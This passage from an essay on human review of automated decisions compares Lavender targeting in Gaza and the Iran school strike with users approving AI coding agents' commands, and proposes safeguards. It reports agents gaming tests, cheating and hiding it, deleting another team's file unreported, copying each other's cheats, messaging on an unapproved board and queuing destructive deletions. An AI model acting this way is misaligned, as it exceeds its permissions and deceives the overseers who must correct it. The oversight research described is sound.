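An invented example shows how the steps compound. Reviewers have 1,000 hours to check a list of 20,000 names, of which 1,000 are wrong. That gives them three minutes a name, enough to catch half of the mistakes, so 500 get through. Staff then lower the threshold until the list has 37,000 names and 3,700 mistakes. The same 1,000 hours now allow 97 seconds a name. If the reviewers catch only a quarter of the mistakes, 2,775 get through, more than five times as many as before.

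The testimony supports some of these steps better than others. B. described the shortage, the shouting and the lower threshold himself. The officers also linked the length of the list to the weakness of the check, saying that software took over most of the work of incriminating people when the army went from a few dozen senior targets to tens of thousands of operatives. One who used Lavender said statistical reliability was enough under the protocol "because of the scope and magnitude". These accounts describe one large expansion and do not show that the check shrank again each time the threshold fell. B. gave a different reason for checking less, that the machine was usually right, and The Post's sources dated the first cut in corroboration to the outset of the war, before the army had adopted the lists. The check may therefore have been about as short as it could get before the threshold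 began to move, and lowering the threshold would then have meant more mistakes passing the same check.

The loop eventually stopped. E., another of Abraham's sources, attributed the halt mainly to saving bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and others mentioned American pressure. No officer said that mistakes were the reason. By the time it stopped, most of Gaza's homes were damaged or destroyed and nearly everyone had fled, so the programs that linked men to houses no longer worked well.

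### Whether policy or software did the damage

If leaders wanted destruction on this scale, Lavender may have made little difference. The most intense bombing came in the first days, before the army adopted the tool's lists. The army also accepted enormous civilian losses in strikes on men it could identify without Lavender. On 17 October it bombed the Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. A source said the army had authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians, although it knew his location only imprecisely.

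B. said that when the army cut the limit on civilian deaths for junior suspects, it became really difficult to attack, and the army then raised the limit again. Nobody reported that the software had changed in the meantime, so his account suggests that a stricter rule could prevent many strikes even with Lavender running. Abraham and Szor, whose film calls the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act", also place the main responsibility with the people who made the policy.

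Ben Daniel agrees that the intent came first but argues that AI supplied the means. Halevi had told Netanyahu that he lacked approved targets, and B. said the army did not know who Hamas's junior operatives were. A decision to kill all of them would have had little effect without a way to produce their names. Ben Daniel adds that the tools gave the bombing legal cover. The tools divided the bombing into thousands of strikes, each with its own target and approval, and each attack is judged separately under the law. A commander who bombed without targets, as Netanyahu reportedly advised, could not have pointed to a target and an approval for each strike.

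The army might still have bombed without Lavender's names. One of Abraham's sources said the army toppled evacuated high-rises purely for "deterrence", which he considered less ethical than killing low-ranking militants in their homes. The army was also already tracking several thousand men in the first two weeks, though Lavender may have helped to find some of them as an auxiliary tool. For the later campaign, it is fairer to compare the tens of thousands of names with those several thousand than with the few dozen of earlier wars, which makes the software's contribution look larger than it was.

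Part of the disagreement comes from treating the software and the looser rules as competing explanations. Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed in each. In an invented example, an army using the old methods and rules makes 100 strikes that kill one civilian each, for a total of 100 deaths. If software raises the number of strikes to 1,000 and looser rules raise the average to five, the total rises to 5,000.

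| | Old rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 100 deaths | 500 deaths |
| Software | 1,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths |

Removing the software would prevent 4,500 of the 5,000 deaths, and restoring the rules would prevent 4,000. Each side can therefore truthfully say that most of the dead would have lived without the cause it blames. Abraham has treated the causes as joint since his first report on the subject, in November 2023, where he named the looser limits on civilian deaths, the wider permission to bomb non-military targets and the AI system.

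The Israeli military rejects both explanations. It told The Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. Zlochin also says the military designed the system to keep casualties down. RUSI accepts that software could in theory do this by helping analysts combine intelligence into a fuller picture of each target. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt such tools, says they transform the pace of targeting but not its quality. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues that speed itself saves lives because an army that finds enemy forces faster ends the war sooner. The war had lasted 14 months when The Post quoted him, though nobody can say how long it would have lasted with slower targeting.

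Policy looks like the larger cause of the overall death toll, since so much of the killing did not need Lavender. The software was probably close to indispensable for the mass bombing of junior suspects in their homes, once the army had worked through the several thousand men it could identify in other ways. A better human check could have removed men who were not militants, but even when an officer correctly confirmed a target's identity, the rules would still have let the army kill the target's family.

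### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders select and manage targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first month's total averages about 430 a day, almost exactly the Israeli rate in Gaza over the first 35 days of that war. The two militaries may count targets differently, however, and Iran is a much larger country with a conventional army.

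Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. If a government measures its progress by the number of targets it hits, everyone who reviews targets is under pressure to approve them, even if nobody openly demands it.

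On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including 123 children, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Commentators soon connected the strike with AI. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

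No official finding is public. The US military opened an investigation in March, but by July it had released no results and had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Bloomberg published the fullest account so far in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline of one retelling, Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates its text, which lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

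The error long predated the war. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's summary of the American reporting, the military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

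The reported failure was that people did not question an old record because the software had raised no alarm. None of these accounts describes Maven selecting the school as a target. Lavender's reported mistakes were the reverse, because the software selected the wrong man. The pace of the first day gave a staff preparing 1,000 targets less chance of noticing the wrong record, but it cannot explain why the record stayed wrong for more than six years. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staffing cuts are a clearer example of how a check weakens while the procedure stays the same, because fewer people were left to do the checking.

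Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software may now compare old records with recent images, which some of the staff had assumed it already did.

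## When people approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or buying things. As with Lavender, people oversee many agents by approving what the software proposes. A wrong approval usually wastes some of a programmer's time, whereas in Gaza it could kill a family. The comparison is still useful because companies log approvals of agents' actions and have published some of the results, which the Israeli army has not done.

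### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. A user describes a task in ordinary language. The agent reads the project's files, which needs no permission, and decides on a step, such as a command that deletes a folder. In manual mode, the program shows the user the command in a permission prompt before running it. The user can allow the command once, refuse it, or choose not to be asked again about commands of that kind. The agent then moves on to the next step, and a long task can produce dozens of prompts.

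Users can also write allow-rules, which approve a class of commands in advance. A narrow rule might let the agent run a tool that formats code. A broad rule might let it run any Python program, which permits almost everything, because the agent can write a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Another setting, bypass mode, turns the prompts off.

An allow-rule resembles the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists, because each is a single decision that covers cases nobody has seen yet. But a user who writes a careless rule will often suffer the consequences, and so has a reason to be careful that the army's commanders did not have.

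Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some on the user's computer and some on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A user who glanced at the command would have seen a correct way to delete branches. To catch the mistake, they would have had to notice that the command applied to the server and remember what they had meant.

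That user had one big advantage over B., the officer who checked Lavender's names. The user knew what they had asked for, so they had evidence that the agent lacked.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's engineering article puts the share at 93 percent. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend.

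A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the commands they approve. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and wanted, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent of them. Similarly, if the army published its rejection rate for Lavender's nominations, readers could learn little from it unless they also knew how many nominations were wrong.

Users respond differently when the agent presents a plan for the whole task before starting work, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That probably explains part of the difference, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the user has approved dozens of other requests. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, a reason that doesn't apply to a routine command such as listing files.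 The rejections do at least show that the same users are willing to refuse an agent's proposal.

Many users have stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. About 5 percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules with much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

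Experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the tool are less likely to keep using it.

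Watching and interrupting is a different kind of oversight from approval, because the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. It works for a long edit to a file the user can restore, but it doesn't work for a command that deletes a database in half a second, and it would not have worked for an air strike.

The number of prompts makes automatic approval appealing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and the prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At B.'s pace of 20 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 67 minutes.

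### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how reliable those approvals were, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

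Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

B. approved mistakes because his check could not reveal them and because, by his account, the army had told him not to look further. The testers had the dangerous command on the screen, and nobody had told them to approve it. Habit alone can evidently make a check lose most of its effect, even when no commander wants more targets.

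The formula for the value of a check shows roughly how little the approvals added. If people approve 97 percent of safe commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, an approval raises the odds that a command is safe by a factor of 97 ÷ 86.4, or 1.12. After 50 prompts, when people approve 95 percent of dangerous commands, the factor is 97 ÷ 95, or 1.02. In the invented example of 1,000 names, listening for a woman's voice raised the odds by a factor of 1.25. The factors for approvals are approximate because the 97 percent comes from ordinary users rather than the experiment's participants.

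The testers may have done worse than people doing their own work would, because they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. Anthropic was also preparing to replace manual approval as the default, so the result suited it. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

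In the replacement, called auto mode, a second AI model checks each command that could do real damage and blocks it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic gave this model the same commands the testers had seen.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands and missed 116. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 percent, or six, of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Commands that were hard for the software were apparently hard for people too, so adding a tired reviewer after auto mode would have reduced the missed commands only from 116 to 110.

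Anthropic's other figures for auto mode are less favorable. The version described in its engineering article missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The article says that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

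Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence about which method is safer, because users chose the mode themselves. The company advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may contain more dangerous work.

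### What an average cheating rate leaves out

A manager who knows that people approve almost everything might try to solve this by choosing a more trustworthy agent. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it seems to offer the number such a manager needs. It shows how often each of 20 models cheated when working as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

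Cheating here means reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

These differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model. But each figure is an aggregate error rate, like the army's 10 percent, and does not show which runs to worry about. An agent that cheats in 8 percent of runs on average might cheat about once in every 12 runs on every kind of task, or it might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23. If a company's work resembled those two scenarios, the agent would cheat in almost every run.

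The army's sample was more representative than Gray Swan's. Staff reportedly drew it from the list they meant to use, while Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of any particular company's work. The real rate for ordinary tasks could be much lower if the scenarios include unusual temptations, or higher if the work includes temptations that nobody tested.

The margins are also wide. Faisal gives an average of 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A good result applies only to the model tested. Claude Opus 5, the previous version, scored 14.1 percent, and a developer can replace one version with another long before a customer has finished checking the first.

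Bad commands are also rarer among the prompts a person sees than a per-run rate suggests. If an agent cheats in 4.1 percent of runs, each run has 50 prompts, and each cheating run contains one bad command, then about one prompt in 1,200 is bad. That is much rarer than the targets people often missed in Wolfe's visual searches. Reviewers also get less practice at finding bad commands as agents improve.

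Small changes in the instructions can also alter the rate. In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A company that rewords its agents' instructions after measuring their honesty might have to measure it again.

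### Mistakes that spread from one agent to another

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, which creates a problem that testing agents individually cannot reveal. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spread between them. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

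When the agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The 7 percent could be misleading for a team of 16 agents. If they cheated independently, about one would cheat per round on average. Now suppose each has a 7 percent chance of cheating in the first round, and any accepted cheat leads 94 percent of the team to cheat in the second. There is a 69 percent chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round (1 − 0.93¹⁶), in which case about 15 of the 16 cheat in the second. The average cheating rate in the second round is therefore about 65 percent, nine times the rate for a single agent, although the model and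 the rule against cheating are the same.

A small sample is more useful after mistakes have spread. A reviewer who opens three of 16 submissions has only a 19 percent chance of finding a lone cheat, but is almost certain to find one if 15 agents are cheating. A sample from the first round would suggest that the team was nearly honest, but it could soon be out of date, like the army's hand check of Lavender's list.

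Approval itself can encourage agents to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labelled as accepted than the same cheat labelled as rejected. The label came from an automatic test, but a person who approves a bad submission without reading it could leave the same kind of record. With Lavender, a careless approval endangered one household, but in a team of agents it might set a precedent that the other agents follow.

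Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop agents from using it. When Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated, because they had learned a method that worked on the faulty test even if the reviewer rejected it.

These results may not apply to every agent. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. A company whose agents never see each other's work may avoid this effect, but it would need to be sure that they can't. According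 to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

### Reviewing 27 hours of work

The amount of work behind each approval is growing too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon reaches 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

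A person who reviews 27 hours of work in five minutes spends 0.3 percent of the time the work would have taken to do. B.'s 20 seconds were 0.6 percent of a one-hour investigation. If tasks double in length every few months and the reviewer still spends five minutes on each, the share halves with each doubling.

Checking work can be much quicker than doing it. A programmer may need days to find a faster way of sorting a company's records, but only a minute to confirm that the new program gives the same results as the old one. A review that is much shorter than the work is a warning sign only when no such quick test exists. This was true of Lavender's nominations, because there was no quick test for whether a man belonged to Hamas.

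Models are also weaker where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reviewers are therefore most needed for the work that takes them longest to judge.

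A model's time horizon is the task length at which half of its attempts fail. A reviewer of work at that length should start from even odds that it is wrong, which is far worse than the one-in-ten error rate the army reported for Lavender. Many failures will be obvious because the program doesn't run or a test fails, and the success rate is higher on shorter tasks. But someone who has approved a week of successful short tasks may be just as confident in a long one.

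A user can approve every command an agent runs without reviewing the result. Suppose a company asks an agent to make its monthly sales report run faster. The agent makes 200 edits, and one of them skips a step that removes duplicate orders. Each edit is reasonable code, and the report does run faster. A user who checked all 200 prompts only for commands that could damage the computer would approve every one and receive a report with the wrong totals, because the user was deciding whether to permit each command and never checked whether the report was correct. The check on Lavender's names left the same kind of gap, because reviewers checked whether the person was a man.

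Several companies that use auto mode have responded by moving the human check to the end, when engineers review the agent's finished changes. This makes more sense than approving hundreds of fragments, but the finished changes pile up too. Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25 percent more changes. If their engineers spend the same total time on review, they have 20 percent less time for each change.

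### When the agent describes its own work

Engineers reviewing an AI agent's work on a long task often begin with a summary that the agent wrote, and a good summary may persuade them to approve the work. Lavender reportedly gave officers a name and a score without explaining why it had identified the man as a militant, so they could not have been persuaded by a well-written explanation.

An agent's account of its work is unreliable when it matters most. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on tests of five leading models by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do and took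 steps to hide something. A list of incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is, but these cases mean that an agent's summary cannot be treated as independent evidence.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a model checks the agent's commands. It sees the user's messages and the commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results the agent received. Anthropic removes these to prevent the agent from swaying the checker toward a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had already approved something similar. When the engineers included the explanations and results, which a human reviewer normally reads, the checker became worse at catching cases where the agent had gone too far.

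An honest summary can also mislead. An agent that misunderstood the request will describe how well it carried out the task as it understood it. The user can detect this by comparing the summary with what they wanted, which is easier than reading 2,000 lines of code. Summaries are therefore worth keeping as a way to find out what the agent was trying to do, though they are poor evidence that it did it.

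### Mistakes that people can see and undo

Ordinary work with agents lacks much of what made Lavender's errors so terrible. Programmers keep their code under version control, which stores earlier versions, so if an agent ruins a file, the user can usually restore the old one in seconds. Many mistakes are also noticed because the program crashes or a customer complains. With Lavender, however, the officers said that no later step would show that a dead man had been a civilian.

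The best available collection of agents' mistakes is consistent with most of them doing little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI model sorted them by severity. About 79 percent caused either no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17 percent took real effort to fix, and 3.4 percent, or 121 incidents, were irreversible or critical.

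Nobody has verified these reports, and they are not a random sample. People rarely write a public post about an agent that misnamed a file, which would make the true share of serious incidents lower than it is in this collection. But people also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, such as wrong sales totals in their accounts.

An agent may take an action that can be undone and, within a minute, one that can't. It can't unsend an email or take back a password it has published. Anthropic describes a session in which its own agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Such a command can be as short on the screen as one that deletes a temporary file.

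Users also set their own pace. A prompt can wait, and no superior is demanding more approvals. An employee whose manager counts finished changes may feel some of the pressure that B. described, but can still usually stop and read. However, the testers in the experiment became less careful as the prompts mounted, and the published account mentions no demand for speed, so being free to take more time helps only if something leads the reviewer to take it.

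Unlike the officers, the person who approves a command usually suffers if it goes wrong. But there are important exceptions. The file in Gray Swan's scenario belonged to another team, and the branches on the shared server belonged partly to colleagues. When an agent handles customers' data or patients' appointments, the person at the keyboard may never meet the people harmed by its mistakes. Their position is closer to that of the man on Lavender's list, who also had no say in the approval.

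### The case for approving nearly everything

It would be unfair to conclude that people who approve 97 percent of prompts are negligent. Careful reading takes time, and if mistakes are rare and cheap, it can cost more than it saves. Checking a command is worthwhile only when

time the check takes < chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the check catches × time a mistake costs

Suppose one command in 1,000 is a mistake, and a 20-second check catches half of them. If a mistake takes half an hour to repair, 1,000 checks take more than five and a half hours and save 15 minutes, so the user should approve everything and fix what breaks. Checking would be worthwhile only if the average mistake took more than 11 hours to repair.

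The officer who said that one accepts the margin of error and lives with it was making the same kind of argument. His argument fails because the mistakes killed people who had no part in the decision, but it is correct for a programmer working on a personal website.

An average can hide a few mistakes that take very long to repair. If 97 of 100 mistakes take ten minutes each to repair and the other three take 200 hours each, those three account for 600 of the 616 hours lost. A sensible user would then approve routine commands immediately and save their attention for commands that delete, publish or pay. They would still approve nearly everything, perhaps rejecting no more than 3 percent of commands.

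This is the strongest justification for the habits in Anthropic's data, but it depends on users noticing the rare command that deserves attention. The testers mostly did not, even though the vendor had chosen a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic concludes that people should see fewer prompts, because those who see hundreds of harmless ones learn to click through them. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on. That advice is sound for someone who comes to the decision fresh, but a user who has already approved 50 commands that morning may approve the important one out of habit.

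## Safeguards that could keep an approval step effective

An organisation needs to know which mistakes its reviewers miss, and why, before it chooses a safeguard. Slowing down might have helped Anthropic's testers notice the dangerous command on their screens, but it would not have helped an officer who was only listening for a man's voice.

### Measuring whether a check works

An effective check and an ineffective one can have the same low rejection rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20, a rejection rate of 2 percent. A reviewer who rejects 20 cases at random has the same rate but will usually catch none of the mistakes.

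To tell a perfect reviewer from one who rejects about one case in 50 at random, someone can add 50 cases already known to be wrong. The perfect reviewer will reject all 50, and the random one will reject about one. Planted errors directly measure what Wolf calls the "detection rate", the share of a machine's false nominations that a reviewer catches. Airports use the same method when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Anthropic's experiment with a swapped command also used this method, with one planted error per person.

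Reviewers can also reject too much. Someone who turns down half of all cases at random catches half of the mistakes, but at the price of half the correct cases. So it is worth planting some cases known to be correct as well. With both measurements, the ordinary rejection rate becomes useful:

share of cases that are wrong = (rejection rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false rejection rate)

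Suppose reviewers reject 5 percent of ordinary cases, 50 percent of planted mistakes and 1 percent of planted correct cases. Then (5 − 1) ÷ (50 − 1), or about 8 percent, of the ordinary cases are wrong. The reviewers approve half of those, so about 4 percent of the cases they approve are wrong. If reviewers reject planted mistakes and planted correct cases at the same rate, the formula divides by zero, because their rejections don't help identify which cases are wrong.

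If the planted cases are easier to spot than real mistakes, the estimated detection rate will be too high. The army's hand check had found real mistakes, perhaps 30 of them, and staff could have mixed those files in with new ones. The estimate would still be somewhat too high, because those files exclude any mistakes the hand checkers missed.

Planting errors in a system that leads to air strikes is dangerous, because a civilian whose file serves as a test could end up on a tracking list if a reviewer misses the error. To prevent this, an army would need either a block as firm as the one in Anthropic's experiment or test files about invented people. Adding 50 planted mistakes to 1,000 cases would increase reviewers' work by only 5 percent, and it would raise the share of wrong cases they see from 2 percent to nearly 7. The higher share may make them more alert, since people tend to miss errors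 that are rare.

### Matching the safeguard to the failure

Planted errors show that a check is failing but do not repair it. The repair depends on the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Too many nominations for the available reviewers | A cap tied to reviewer hours | Fewer strikes or finished tasks |
| Reviewers adopt the machine's answer | A first judgment before they see it | More time per case |
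| The mistake does not show in what reviewers see | Access to the underlying evidence | More time, and some correct cases rejected |
| An old accuracy figure is applied to new names | A new test whenever the threshold changes | A few hundred careful checks |
| Nobody discovers wrong approvals | Audits with a rule for stopping | Staff time and some needless stops |
| Refusing costs a reviewer more than approving | Protection for those who refuse | Some unjustified refusals |

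A daily cap on the names the software forwards should be based on how many names officers can properly check. If a proper check takes ten minutes, and 50 officers each have six hours a day for it, they can check 1,800 names a day. The software should then forward no more than 1,800 a day, however many people score above the threshold. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would take about three weeks. The delay would be a real military disadvantage, because militants whose names officers had not yet checked could go on fighting.

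No experiment has tested such a cap on a targeting staff. The best evidence, which is indirect, is that the testers refused the dangerous command much less often after answering 50 prompts. This suggests limiting how many decisions a person makes in a row as well as in a day. A cap works only if the organisation has first decided what a reviewer must examine, so it would have changed nothing for B. if his instructions had stayed the same.

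A legal minimum for decision time has the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defensive systems. B. took 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum. The group cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, as evidence that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. Those findings concern noticing what is happening nearby, so they don't show how long it takes to establish whether a man belongs to Hamas. The group itself says time is necessary but not sufficient.

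An approval is of little use if the person giving it misunderstands what it will set in motion, as the group's account of the two Patriot accidents in 2003 shows. After a battery shot down a friendly aircraft, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The system then engaged automatically and another friendly aircraft was lost. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would allow this. Training and screen design therefore matter, as well as the time available for the decision.

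Asking reviewers for their own judgment first addresses a different weakness, which is that people are swayed by an answer they have already seen. Patterson and Kunar describe laboratory work on mammograms that supports this safeguard, but it is harder to arrange when the machine picks the cases. An army could hide the scores and mix in files of people whom the software had not nominated. Reviewers would then have to decide from the evidence, and their mistakes on the added files would show how readily they see guilt in ordinary people. This would add work and intrude on the privacy of people nobody suspected. The added files would also need the same block as planted errors.

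Reviewers need evidence to form their own judgment, preferably evidence that the software lacked. The alternative is what Wolf calls a "human plausibility test", in which reviewers look at some of the data the software used and ask whether the result seems right. Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace how a complex system combined its many features, especially in the time available in military operations. Access to records, such as a date of birth or recent employment, therefore looks more promising than a longer explanation of the score. Explanations can even do harm, as they did with Anthropic's automatic checker.

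When an army lowers the score at which a system like Lavender marks someone as a target, it should hand-check a random sample of the added names before acting on any of them. Giving officers more evidence on each case won't show them that the whole list has changed. If a careful check takes an hour, 50 officers could check a sample of 300 names in six hours.

A system also needs a new test when its surroundings change. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the image-recognition part of the US military's Maven system was trained on Middle Eastern data, mainly from Afghanistan, and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022, so its operators had to add satellite images of Ukraine. The evacuation of northern Gaza was a comparably large change for any software that used data on addresses and phones.

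### Rules for stopping and protection for refusing

An audit after the fact can find errors that every earlier check missed, but it changes nothing unless a bad result has consequences. Suppose auditors investigate 100 randomly chosen approvals, and the rule is to suspend approvals if five or more are wrong. The table shows how often this rule would trigger a suspension.

| Share of approvals that are really wrong | Chance that the audit stops the process |
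|---|---|
| 2 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 56 percent |
| 10 percent | 98 percent |

An organisation that could tolerate a 2 percent error rate would stop needlessly in about one audit in 20, and would almost never continue if the rate were 10 percent. At an hour a file, each audit would take ten officers one long day. The hard part is setting the threshold in advance and giving the power to stop to someone who does not answer to the commander asking for targets. Otherwise, after a bad result on a busy day, people are likely to dispute the auditors' methods instead of stopping.

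When a decision cannot be undone, auditors should sample approved cases before anyone acts on them, because an investigation after a strike can protect only the people still on the list.

Audits also make wrong approvals riskier for the reviewer, while protecting reviewers who refuse makes it safer to do so. In the earlier example, where someone discovered one mistaken approval in 20, an officer who thought only of himself would refuse a name once he put the chance of error above 20 percent. If protection reduced what he stood to lose by refusing by three quarters, he would refuse at anything above 5 percent. If one name in ten on the list were wrong, he would then refuse every name he knew nothing else about.

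Officers who reject names could be protected in several ways. The superior who counts targets need not learn who rejected which name. A rejected name could go to a second reviewer who has not seen the rejection, and a commander who wanted to overrule both reviewers would have to sign for it and give a reason. The evidence for this safeguard is thinner than for the others and consists mostly of testimony, such as that of Unit 8200's former leaders, who said that junior analysts had lost their direct access to senior commanders. Some officers will also abuse the protection or reject names out of excessive caution. The planted correct cases would reveal this, since a suitably careful officer would not reject many of them.

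### Grading by the harm of a mistake

Reviewers cannot apply all of these safeguards to every decision, and those who try will be worn out when an important case arrives. It is sensible to review high-stakes decisions more closely, but the result depends on whose stakes count. The Israeli army reportedly reserved analysts' time for targets identified as senior commanders, so it gave the closest review to cases where it would gain the most from a correct identification, even though the purpose of the review is to catch incorrect ones.

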